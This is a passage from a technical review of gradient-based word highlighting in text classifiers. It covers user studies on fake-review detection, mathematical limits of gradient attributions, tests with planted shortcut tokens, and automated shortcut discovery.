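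Qu and colleagues got the patterns by giving the 30 words to four commercial language models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asking what writing habits could explain them. They then tested whether the nine resulting patterns contained real information by adding them to the models' instructions. All four models classified the Chicago reviews more accurately with the patterns than without, by 2 to 5 percentage points. The gains are modest and apply to the whole set, so any single pattern could still be wrong.

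In a second test, Qu and colleagues tried the classifier on reviews of hotels in New York, Houston and Los Angeles. It was right 74.0% of the time using only individual words, and 77.9% when they added a score for how well each review fitted each pattern. In these cities, the local city name was a strong sign of a fake, as "Chicago" was in Chicago. The word "Chicago" is therefore a shortcut that fails for hotels in other cities, but it reflects fake reviewers' habit of naming the place in full, which holds in those cities too.

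A highlight on "Chicago" cannot show this. One developer might dismiss the word as an accident of the data, and another might accept it because the reviews are about Chicago. Both would be partly wrong, and nothing in the display would correct them. The highlights came from the exact weights of a linear model, so they had none of the inaccuracy that gradient explanations of a neural network can have.

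When they saw the patterns, all eight participants began to reason about styles of writing instead of single words. Seven of them accepted some patterns and rejected others, mostly according to whether the pattern agreed with what they already believed about fake reviews. Qu and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust. It may equally be belief bias applied to patterns instead of words, because a person who accepts only the reasons that sound right is no better protected against a plausible false one. We can't tell which reading is correct from the interviews without figures on how often people were right. If everyone saw the bare highlights first, as the numbering of the phases suggests, some of the change may have come from practice.

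A larger crowd study by Qu, Arguello and Wang (2025) measured performance. They report in their summary that, among 220 participants, those who had seen the patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without a classifier's help than those who had seen only the predictive words. This fits the result of Arora and colleagues, whose participants learned more from lists of influential words than from highlights in individual reviews. In both studies, people could reuse general information. But Qu and colleagues' participants learned to recognise fake reviews, not to judge whether a classifier recognises them for good reasons.

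### Highlights beside written explanations

Like the eight interviewees, the 166 online shoppers in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) found highlighted words hard to interpret. The study recruited them through the survey site Prolific and excluded 26 others who failed attention checks. Each shopper saw six product reviews and compared two explanations, shown beside each review, of why it was genuine or fake. One explanation consisted of highlighted words and the other was a short written account.

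The highlights came from LRP, and ChatGPT wrote the other explanations. Naveed and colleagues first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews. They then instructed ChatGPT to look for the signs those people mentioned, such as exaggerated praise or a story that contradicts itself. ChatGPT's explanation for one review mentioned that the writer had bought the same product for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday.

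Participants compared highlighting with the written account on 13 items, using a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written account much better).

| Quality | Average preference for the written account |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

There is little doubt about the preference. Naveed and colleagues treated the 996 sets of ratings as independent, although each person supplied six. If each person counted only once, the average for satisfaction would still be more than 16 standard errors above zero (calculated here from the published figures). Apart from mental effort, the qualities correlated with one another at between 0.87 and 0.99, so people were mostly expressing one general liking, and the six rows are not six separate findings.

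Naveed and colleagues report that the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively in open comments, but they give no count. People called the highlights confusing or arbitrary, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights" explaining why the words were relevant. A few liked the highlights because they were quick to read. The complaint resembles that of the eight people who puzzled over "Chicago", who could see which words mattered but not why.

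The comparison was uneven because the two explanations differed in more than format. They described different classifiers, since ChatGPT judged each review itself and explained its own judgment. ChatGPT was also instructed to write a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation, so it is not surprising that people found it convincing and trusted it. Nobody checked whether the written reasons reflected how ChatGPT had reached its verdict. Naveed and colleagues measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether they judged more reviews correctly. In the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, people who rated an explanation as more helpful tended to do worse.

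Naveed and colleagues also say that highlighting suits tasks like sentiment classification better than fake-review detection, because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, unlike positive and negative ones. Their result does not conflict with Rahimi and Jain's finding that participants readily accepted highlights, because those participants were judging sentiment and had no written alternative.

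### Why people might accept random highlights

Participants accepted about half of the random highlights. Rahimi and Jain suspected that participants invented a connection between the highlighted words and the label. Participants may instead have read the whole review and agreed because the label was right, or the reviews may have contained so much praise or complaint that even random highlights included some. More than one of these explanations may be true, and most of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

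The amount of sentiment in random words is the easiest to quantify. When Lu and colleagues hid all but five random words of a film review, crowd workers recognised the label of 25 reviews out of 100. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the random highlights in the survey were equally revealing and that everybody agreed with those. They would account for nearly half of the observed agreement, and people would need to accept only about 36% of the remaining random highlights to reach the published average. The true share of revealing highlights could be lower, because Rahimi and Jain excluded the five words with the highest gradient scores. It could also be higher, because five words make up more of a short product review than of a long film review.

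The sentiment effect in the first experiment by Schuff and colleagues supports the idea that people judged the whole review. In that experiment, people's own sense of what matters influenced their ratings of what mattered to the model. If this happens when the question is explicitly about the model, it could easily happen with Rahimi and Jain's looser question. But the effect was small compared with that of colour, and it did not recur. Nguyen's results also count against a simple version of this idea. His crowd workers could read the whole film review too, but random highlights seem to have drawn their attention away from it, perhaps partly because of the quiz beforehand.

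The eight lab participants show that people look for reasons, but not that the search ends in acceptance. Those participants were more puzzled than reassured, and the words they saw were real predictors, not random ones. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) proposes two hypotheses that may explain the difference. People should agree with a model more when they lack the intuition to judge it, and when they do have intuitions, they should agree more if the explanation fits them. Almost everybody has intuitions about sentiment. A random highlight that happens to include "warm" fits them easily, whereas people would need some ingenuity to explain "table".

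Lai and Tan's experiment is a cleaner test of whether people make up reasons for highlighted words, because the other two explanations hardly apply. Participants could barely tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, so neither reading the whole review nor spotting clues among the randomly highlighted words would have led them to the classifier's label. Yet they followed the label more often when it came with random highlights than when they saw the label alone. The highlights themselves must have been persuasive. People may have made up reasons for them, or the mere sight of highlights may have made the label seem based on evidence. Lai and Tan did not ask participants which it was.

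People may also accept random highlights out of simple deference. The workers in the experiments by Schuff and colleagues followed random shades closely, and they were right to, because the colours were their only information about the model. A participant in Rahimi and Jain's survey might likewise have accepted a random highlight without inventing a reason for it, taking it as a report of which words RoBERTa had used and seeing no grounds to dispute it.

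An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by putting wrong labels on some reviews. People who judge the whole text would reject a wrong label whichever words were highlighted. People who defer to the display would accept it, and people who invent reasons would accept it when they could find support for it in the highlighted words. Asking participants to write down their reasons would help tell the last two groups apart, and hiding the unhighlighted text would show how much the random words convey by themselves.

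## What the mathematics of a gradient can and cannot show

Gradient scores can miss the words that produced a prediction even when the software computes every derivative without error and the reader takes in every score exactly, knows how the tool computed it and never invents a reason. A few lines of algebra show this.

### Two words of praise and a gradient of zero

Take a classifier whose score for "positive" depends on two words. Let a be 1 if "excellent" appears in the review and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for "superb". The score is

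s = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

With neither word, the score is 0. Either word alone raises it to 1, and the second word adds nothing.

For a review with both words, a = b = 1, so 1 − a − b is −1 and the maximum is 0. A small change in a or b leaves 1 − a − b negative, so the score stays at 1 and both components of the gradient are zero. Yet removing both words lowers the score from 1 to 0, so together they are the classifier's entire reason for the label.

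This is the saturation problem mentioned earlier. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a small network of this kind. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, because the product is still zero. Deleting one word at a time also fails, because the remaining word keeps the score at 1. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that a test that deletes words one after another will wrongly rate the first word removed as useless.

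Dividing the saliency scores by their total can make the display worse. Suppose the classifier also adds 0.01 to its score when the word "film" appears. In a review with all three words, the gradients are 0, 0 and 0.01, so "film" gets a share of 1.00. The display would strongly highlight "film", which adds only 0.01 to the classifier's score, and would not highlight the two words that together add 1.

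Saturation in the final sigmoid is less of a problem because it shrinks all gradients by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of words unchanged. In the example, the flattening happens before the sigmoid and affects only some words, so it changes the ranking.

### What integrated gradients cost

Integrated gradients can deal with this example. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

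IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

where F is the network's output, x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and t runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them. If the baseline has neither "excellent" nor "superb", then a and b both equal t along the path. The classifier's score rises as 2t until t reaches ½ and then stays at 1. Each derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each word scores ½. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the review and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline.

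The method needs more computation because the software has to add up gradients at many points, though Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 are usually enough. The bigger drawback is that somebody has to choose the baseline. If the baseline is the same review without "superb", the classifier's score is 1 along the whole path and both words score zero. Neither result is wrong, because they compare the review with different baselines, the first with no praise and the second with some already.

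For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input for a text network. Most points on the path don't correspond to real words either, so the final score includes gradients from inputs unlike anything in the training data.

Zero is not automatically a neutral baseline for integrated gradients. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two image networks that give identical outputs, although one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their raw gradients are the same, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline explain them differently. Using a black image as the baseline for both networks removes the discrepancy. For reasons like this, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature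 Attribution* that researchers should report the assumptions behind their scores, including the baseline.

### Class scores can change while probabilities stay the same

The next problem arises in classifiers that compute a separate logit for each class. These classifiers turn the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens if we add the same function of the input, h(x), to every logit. The probability of class i becomes

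e^(fᵢ + h) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + h) = e^h e^(fᵢ) / (e^h Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

If we add the same function h to every logit fᵢ, the factor e^h cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇h, and h can be any differentiable function. Two classifiers with identical predictions can therefore have very different logit gradients.

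The log-probability does not have this problem. Its gradient is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Adding h to every logit adds ∇h to the first term and Σⱼ pⱼ∇h to the sum. The probabilities add up to 1, so Σⱼ pⱼ∇h equals ∇h and the two additions cancel. The loss on a predicted label is −log pᵢ, so its gradient doesn't change either.

Suppose the logit for "positive" is 2 when "great" appears, and the logit for "negative" is 0. The probability of "positive" is then about 0.88. Now suppose that "film" adds 5 to both logits whenever it appears.

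| Quantity differentiated | Gradient for "great" | Gradient for "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "positive", original | 2 | 0 |
| Logit for "positive", with the addition | 2 | 5 |
| Log-probability of "positive", either version | 0.24 | 0 |

A tool that differentiates the logit would highlight "film" most strongly in the second version, although the word doesn't affect any probability. The toolkit that Rahimi and Jain used differentiates the loss, so their highlights don't have this problem. The single logit of the two-class classifier described earlier doesn't have it either, because that logit is the difference between two class logits, and the amount added to both cancels.

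*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect by altering a real image network in a way that distorts heatmaps based on logits but not those based on probabilities. The problem can also matter in networks that nobody has tampered with, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not directly determine any term shared by all the logits.

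It is therefore puzzling that logit gradients often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also contain an implicit model of what each class typically looks like. In their experiments with images, the gradients became better at identifying pixels the classifier could do without when training improved this implicit model, and worse when training damaged it. If the same is true of text, a logit gradient might highlight typical words of praise in a positive review even when the classifier relied on something else.

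Loss gradients have a weaker version of the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid oscillation, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. Two classifiers can therefore agree almost perfectly but have very different gradients. The risk is greatest for confident predictions, where the loss gradient is close to zero and noise left over from training can easily exceed it.

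### Why a list of words cannot explain "not good"

Consider two classifiers that score a phrase using only the words "good" and "not". Let u be 1 if "good" appears and v be 1 if "not" appears. The first classifier handles negation and the second adds up a fixed weight for each word:

s₁ = u − 2uv

s₂ = 2 − u − 2v

For the phrase "not good", both classifiers give a score of −1. The derivatives of s₁ are 1 − 2v for "good" and −2u for "not", which equal −1 and −2 for this phrase. The derivatives of s₂ are −1 and −2 everywhere. The two explanations are therefore identical, including their signs.

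| Words present | Classifier that handles negation | Classifier with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | −1 | −1 |
| "good" only | 1 | 1 |
| "not" only | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 2 |

In a phrase without "not", adding "good" raises the first classifier's score from 0 to 1 but lowers the second's from 2 to 1, because the second treats "good" as a criticism wherever it appears. A reader cannot tell from the saliency scores which classifier produced them. Even deleting either word alone gives the same result in both classifiers, and their results differ only when both words are deleted.

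When inputs interact, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, while another method from economics splits it equally. The researchers call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective, and say integrated gradients don't address interactions or the logic a network uses.

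A gradient also does not show why a word matters to the classifier. It depends only on the function the network computes, so two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, even if their training data differed. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue, because scores should not depend on irrelevant details of how a network was built. But a person judging the classifier's reasons may need to know how it learned them. For example, the link between "Chicago" and fake reviews could come from a writing habit or from an accident of the data, and if both produced the same function, a person could not tell from the gradients which one was responsible.

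### Do simple gradients fall under the impossibility theorem?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on some attribution methods. They imagine a user who wants to know how a model's output would respond if one feature changed slightly. The user has two possible answers in mind, for example that the output would rise or that it would fall, and must choose between them using only the feature's attribution score. The theorem says that any rule for choosing satisfies

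specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the first answer is true, and sensitivity is its chance when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the answer. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the score offers no guaranteed improvement on guessing. The result holds under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.
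- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline is at least partly outside the small range that interests the user.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine either answer near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. For methods with these properties, it can be proved that changing the function away from the input can give the score any desired value without changing the model's behaviour near the input. Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. In one version of the model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1. In another, it rises to 1.5 when the feature is 0.75, then falls to 1. Both get an integrated gradients score of 1, but increasing the feature slightly from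 its actual value would raise the first output and lower the second.

The theorem does not apply to simple gradients, because they are not complete. In the saturation example, the gradients for "excellent" and "superb" add up to 0, as do the products of gradient and input, but the output differs from the baseline by 1. In the one-feature example, the gradients are 1 and −2, which correctly distinguish the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient, where it exists, is always enough to determine whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, and that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on this question in the worst case.

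This exemption doesn't make gradients reliable for larger changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested several methods on networks trained on five collections of tabular data and three of images, changing each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method performed about as well as guessing on images. The researchers think the tabular models may have been simple enough for a local slope to be informative. They did not test text classifiers, but networks like BERT are complex.

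*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, does cover raw gradients. It compares the set of functions that could have produced a given prediction with the smaller set that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the smaller set is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random noise. If the model could be any differentiable function, a gradient is not informative, because it fixes the slope at one point but allows the function to bend arbitrarily sharply on either side. Gradients do become informative if we already know that the function's slopes and curvature are small. The usefulness of a gradient therefore depends on how smooth the classifier is, which a highlight cannot show. The result does not show that gradients are useless in practice, since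 a trained classifier is not just any differentiable function.

### Faithful to which changes?

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness in a way that makes this dependence explicit. They work at Guide Labs, which trains language models to be interpretable from the start. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a particular model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ. The second, validity, is that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, for example by including texts with masked words.

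The saturation example shows why the set of interventions matters. Multiplying gradients by inputs correctly predicts that removing "excellent" has no effect. It also predicts no effect from removing both words, but doing so lowers the score by 1. The explanation therefore satisfies agreement for single deletions but fails it for the pair, unless the tolerance is at least 1.

Madsen and colleagues claim that gradient methods violate agreement, because gradients measure sensitivity to infinitesimal changes while people usually care about removing a word or changing it substantially. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that ordinary training does not guarantee agreement. A neural network may be nearly linear over the changes that matter, in which case the gradient would predict their effects well. The researchers are right that users can't tell this from the gradient alone, but users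 can compare its predictions with what happens when they change the text. The researchers also have an interest in the stronger claim, since they present their own model as the remedy.

### Sensitivity close to one input

What a gradient does establish is how the output responds to very small changes around one input. The estimate g · δ introduced earlier, the gradient multiplied by a small change to the embeddings, has a known margin of error. If K is an upper limit on the function's curvature along the way, a standard result in calculus gives

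|f(x + δ) − f(x) − g · δ| ≤ ½ K |δ|²

The left side is the error in the gradient's prediction. If K is 2, the error is at most 0.01 for a change of length 0.1, but could be up to 9 for a change of length 3. Replacing a word swaps its embedding for another word's, which may be too far away for the prediction to be accurate. Developers rarely know K for a language classifier, so they can't tell from the formula how far to trust the gradient.

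A non-zero gradient means that the output depends at least slightly on that word's embedding, but the output can also depend on a word whose gradient is zero, as the example of "excellent" and "superb" showed. In a network like BERT, where every word can influence how the network processes the others, nearly every word probably has a non-zero gradient, including words that a writer could change in any way without changing the label.

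## Tests with planted and natural shortcuts

A reader can use highlights to spot a shortcut only if the highlights mark the words that make up the shortcut. This is hard to check on an ordinary classifier because nobody knows for certain which words it used. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut in the training data, so that they know which words a faithful highlight should mark.

### Building a classifier with a known fault

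Bastings and colleagues developed a careful version of this test for text. In its simplest form, it has six steps:

1. They invented two tokens that never occur in the data, one to signal each label.
2. They copied randomly chosen texts, inserted one of the tokens at a random place in each copy, and gave the copy the label that the token signalled, whatever the text said.
3. They added the copies to the real data, which made it 20% larger, and trained a classifier on the mixture. They trained a second classifier on the real data alone.
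4. They tested both classifiers on new texts that all contained one of the tokens.
5. They ran each attribution method on the first classifier and ranked the tokens of each text by score.
6. They counted how often the planted token came first.

The fourth step checks that the classifier uses the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the mixture gave at least 99.7% of the new texts the label indicated by the planted token, so they had learned the rule. Classifiers trained only on real data scored 50%, so nothing else in these texts indicated the label. Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the token contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

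On average, the faulty classifiers were at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the others on ordinary test texts, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to suspect them.

Real shortcuts often involve more than one word, as in "3 out of 10", where the "3" means nothing by itself. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted two harder rules. In one, a token signalled the label only if another special token was also present. In the other, two tokens appeared together and their order decided the label. They also scattered single tokens from these rules among the real texts without changing the labels, so that no single token predicted the label.

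The tests used short sentences from film reviews, full IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The classifiers were BERT and an LSTM, an older network that processes a text one word at a time. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut, averaged here over the three collections. Only the top token counts for the one-token rule, and the top two count for the others. The figures for integrated gradients and LIME come from one of the better settings for each.

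| Classifier and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, length of gradient | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| BERT, dot product | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 80% | 57% | 60% |
| BERT, LIME | 99% | 75% | 75% |
| LSTM, length of gradient | 77% | 51% | 53% |
| LSTM, dot product | 100% | 60% | 87% |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| LSTM, LIME | 100% | 78% | 77% |

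For BERT, the length of the gradient found the planted tokens almost every time. Its worst result was 87%, on long IMDB reviews with the token-in-context rule. It also beat methods that need more computation and that many researchers had considered superior. This is strong evidence that a simple gradient can reveal when a classifier relies on a shortcut.

On the LSTM, gradient length found only about half of the tokens in the two-token rules. It probably tended to rank one token in a pair first and the other much lower. With ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, a reader would have had to go 50 tokens down the ranking, on average, to find both. A developer who sees "3" highlighted without "out of 10" may not recognise the rule.

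Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradient length works better on BERT because BERT has residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged and may make the gradients less noisy. Whatever the reason, a method that works on one network can fail on another. Each result also comes from a single trained classifier. The planted tokens are easier to find than most natural shortcuts because they determine the label completely, while a natural shortcut usually shares its influence with other words.

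### Why the dot product failed on BERT

The dot product scored only 43% on BERT, but its average ranks suggest that when it didn't put the planted token first, it tended to put it near the bottom. With the one-token rule on short film-review sentences, it put the planted token first in 29% of texts, yet the token's average rank was 17th, compared with 11th for a random order. The token's average rank in the other 71% of texts must therefore have been between 23rd and 24th, which is close to the bottom of a sentence of this length. The same calculation gives about 257th for the IMDB reviews and 55th for the Wikipedia comments, which are also close to the bottom.

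The planted token therefore usually ranked either first or nearly last. Bastings and colleagues kept the sign of the dot product, so a token near the bottom had one of the most negative scores in the text. The size of the score apparently reflected the token's importance, but its sign was often wrong.

BERT's design offers a likely explanation, although Bastings and colleagues do not discuss it. BERT adds other vectors to each word's embedding x, mainly to mark the word's position in the text. Call their sum p. It then rescales x + p to a standard size before passing it to the first layer. Making x + p slightly longer therefore changes nothing in the rest of the network, and the gradient in that direction is practically zero:

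g · (x + p) = 0, so g · x = −g · p

The dot product for a word is thus minus the dot product of its gradient and a vector that doesn't depend on the word, so its sign is a poor guide to whether the word supports the prediction. Its size can still be informative, because a long gradient tends to have a large dot product, positive or negative, with most vectors.

The same step in BERT also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. This makes the entries of the gradient add up to almost zero, so a method that averages them should fail too. In BERT, that method did fail, finding only 34% to 46% of the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues attribute another team's poor results to averaging. That team found a planted token only 12% to 13% of the time.

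This matters for Rahimi and Jain's survey because its highlights probably came from the absolute value of the dot product, which Bastings and colleagues did not test. Taking the absolute value should move many planted tokens from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so 43% is probably too low for the survey's highlights. The highlights would still depend partly on the position vector, so 99% may be too high. If the tool used the length of the gradient instead, the results for BERT are encouraging, though the survey's classifier was RoBERTa. RoBERTa rescales its embeddings in the same way, so the argument about the dot product also applies to it. A direct test would require planting a token in RoBERTa's training data and ranking words with the survey's exact tool.

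### Reviews in which only "a" and "the" matter

Zhou and colleagues use a different procedure to ensure that a classifier relies on known words. They randomly relabel 12,000 beer reviews, so that nothing in the original text predicts the label. Then they change every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A classifier that ignores the articles can only guess, so one that gets more than 97% of the reviews right must be using them.

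The test on these reviews used attention weights from an LSTM classifier, not gradients. These weights determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than expected by chance. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%.

Zhou and colleagues then made the articles informative in one half of each review and meaningless in the other. When the second half was informative, the meaningless articles got 12.6% of the attention and the informative ones got 12.0%. Someone reading the attention weights as an explanation could not have told which articles the classifier used.

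They also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. In the simpler experiment, these models selected the articles almost perfectly, with one exception. But when half of the articles were meaningless, some models selected meaningless articles and missed informative ones. A classifier may ignore some of the selected words even when it can see only those words.

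The researchers did test simple gradients on images, along with four other methods. They randomly relabelled photographs of two similar bird species. They then altered part of each photograph that had received one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, so a network had to use the alteration to label the photographs correctly. None of the methods consistently assigned all the credit to the region that the alteration covered or, in unaltered photographs, would have covered. SHAP did best, but it still assigned an average of only 69% of the credit to regions that covered 40% of the image. Bastings and colleagues' results show that failures on images don't necessarily carry over to text. In an early version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the problems may be less severe with natural data than with artificially altered data.

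In their image tests, a network that had learned to look for a watermark could choose the other label because the watermark was missing, and the methods were often worse at showing this than at showing reliance on a watermark that was present. Similarly, a text classifier may label a review negative because it contains no praise, but highlighting can only mark words that are in the review.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before anyone relies on an attribution method. Developers should train a model that must use a known feature and check that the method highlights that feature, then apply the method to the model they care about. The differences between BERT and the LSTM suggest that the dry run should use the same type of network as that model and exactly the same scoring method.

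### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In these tests, a program looked for words that the researchers had planted, but a developer usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The evidence on unsuspected shortcuts comes mainly from images.

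The researchers trained networks to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if this changed its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

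They then compared the explanations of faulty and normal networks. When they knew the signal and applied the methods to images that contained it, simple gradients and the other attribution methods could reveal the tag or the stripes, but were less effective for the blur. When the images did not contain the signal, explanations of the faulty networks gave no conclusive sign of a problem. The methods also produced false alarms, in which a normal network appeared to rely on a signal it did not use.

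In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible false signals. Some participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image. Others saw one of two other kinds of explanation or only the predictions. No explanation helped the unwarned group detect the fault. In the warned group, the only method that helped was one that measures how much a network depends on a concept chosen in advance, and it helped only when the signals were visible.

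*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents another way to test explanations when the signal is unknown. Its subtitle is more hopeful, stating that some explanations "may be effective".

Single-word shortcuts in text are more like the hospital tag than the blur, because a reader can see and name them. Shortcuts based on sentence length or writing style are closer to the blur. To find even a single-word shortcut, developers must look at texts that contain it. If a telltale word appears in 2% of reviews, someone who inspects 30 random reviews has only a 45% chance of seeing it. Choosing texts with unusual words or phrases would be better, but it already requires some idea of what might be wrong.

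False alarms could happen in text too. Bastings and colleagues scored only highlights from classifiers that used the planted tokens, so their 99% doesn't measure how often the gradient would highlight a strange token that the classifier had never learned to use.

### Using highlights to generate hypotheses

A highlight can still be useful if a developer treats it as a suggestion to investigate. The developer loses only the time it takes to test and reject a false alarm, and a correct highlight may point to a fault that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

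Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find such a fault in a network that predicted what kind of answer a question called for. The network sensibly treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, but it also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, presumably because of a coincidence in the training data. Few people would have thought to test the name "Charles", but a developer who has seen it highlighted can write questions such as "When did Charles move to Leeds?" and check whether the network mistakes them for yes-or-no questions.

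Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used attributions in this way to find words that networks ignored. They calculated integrated gradients for the words in each question, with an empty question as the baseline, and noticed that important words often had low attributions. To test whether the networks ignored these words, they changed the questions. A network that ignores the word that determines the correct answer will often give the same answer when that word is replaced. The most damaging changes reduced one visual question-answering network's accuracy from 61.1% to 19%.

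The 19% doesn't measure how often the network would fail on ordinary questions, because the researchers designed the changes to cause errors. But it confirms the flaw without relying on the attributions being faithful, and they may not be, since a low score can also belong to a word that the network uses, as the example of "excellent" and "superb" showed. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) also uses word scores to write questions that the model gets wrong, but for systems that could answer blind people's questions about images.

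Anyone who can edit a text and rerun the classifier can check a suspected reason. The earlier review read, "My brother gave it 3 out of 10 and I cannot think why, I loved it." Changing the rating to "9 out of 10" and "cannot think why" to "can see why" leaves the reviewer's own opinion the same. If the predicted label changes from negative to positive, the classifier is relying on the brother's rating. Because the edit changes a few words besides the rating, a careful developer would try several versions. This kind of edit is called a counterfactual because it shows what the classifier would have done if the suspect words had been different and the correct label the same.

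### Finding and testing shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for shortcuts and the edits that test them. They don't use attribution scores to form hypotheses. Instead, a language model reads training texts and suggests suspicious patterns. Their method, published in August 2026, works like this:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might predict a label but are not needed for the task. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
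2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. A further test looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. It keeps the pattern if the classifier still predicts that label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The short program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
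5. The researchers compare the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. They consider the shortcut confirmed if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues studied. The search produced 625 suggestions, which they narrowed to ten patterns. The edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows some of them, and the change in probability was apparently measured on BERT.

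| Pattern | Label it suggests | Change after edit (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | follows | −15.0 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neutral | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | −7.4 | neither |

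The first pattern resembles the word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues found by hand. That kind of rule is too abstract for a highlight to show clearly, but the program can specify it exactly. The method cannot find shortcuts that nobody can write as a short program, such as a general style of writing.

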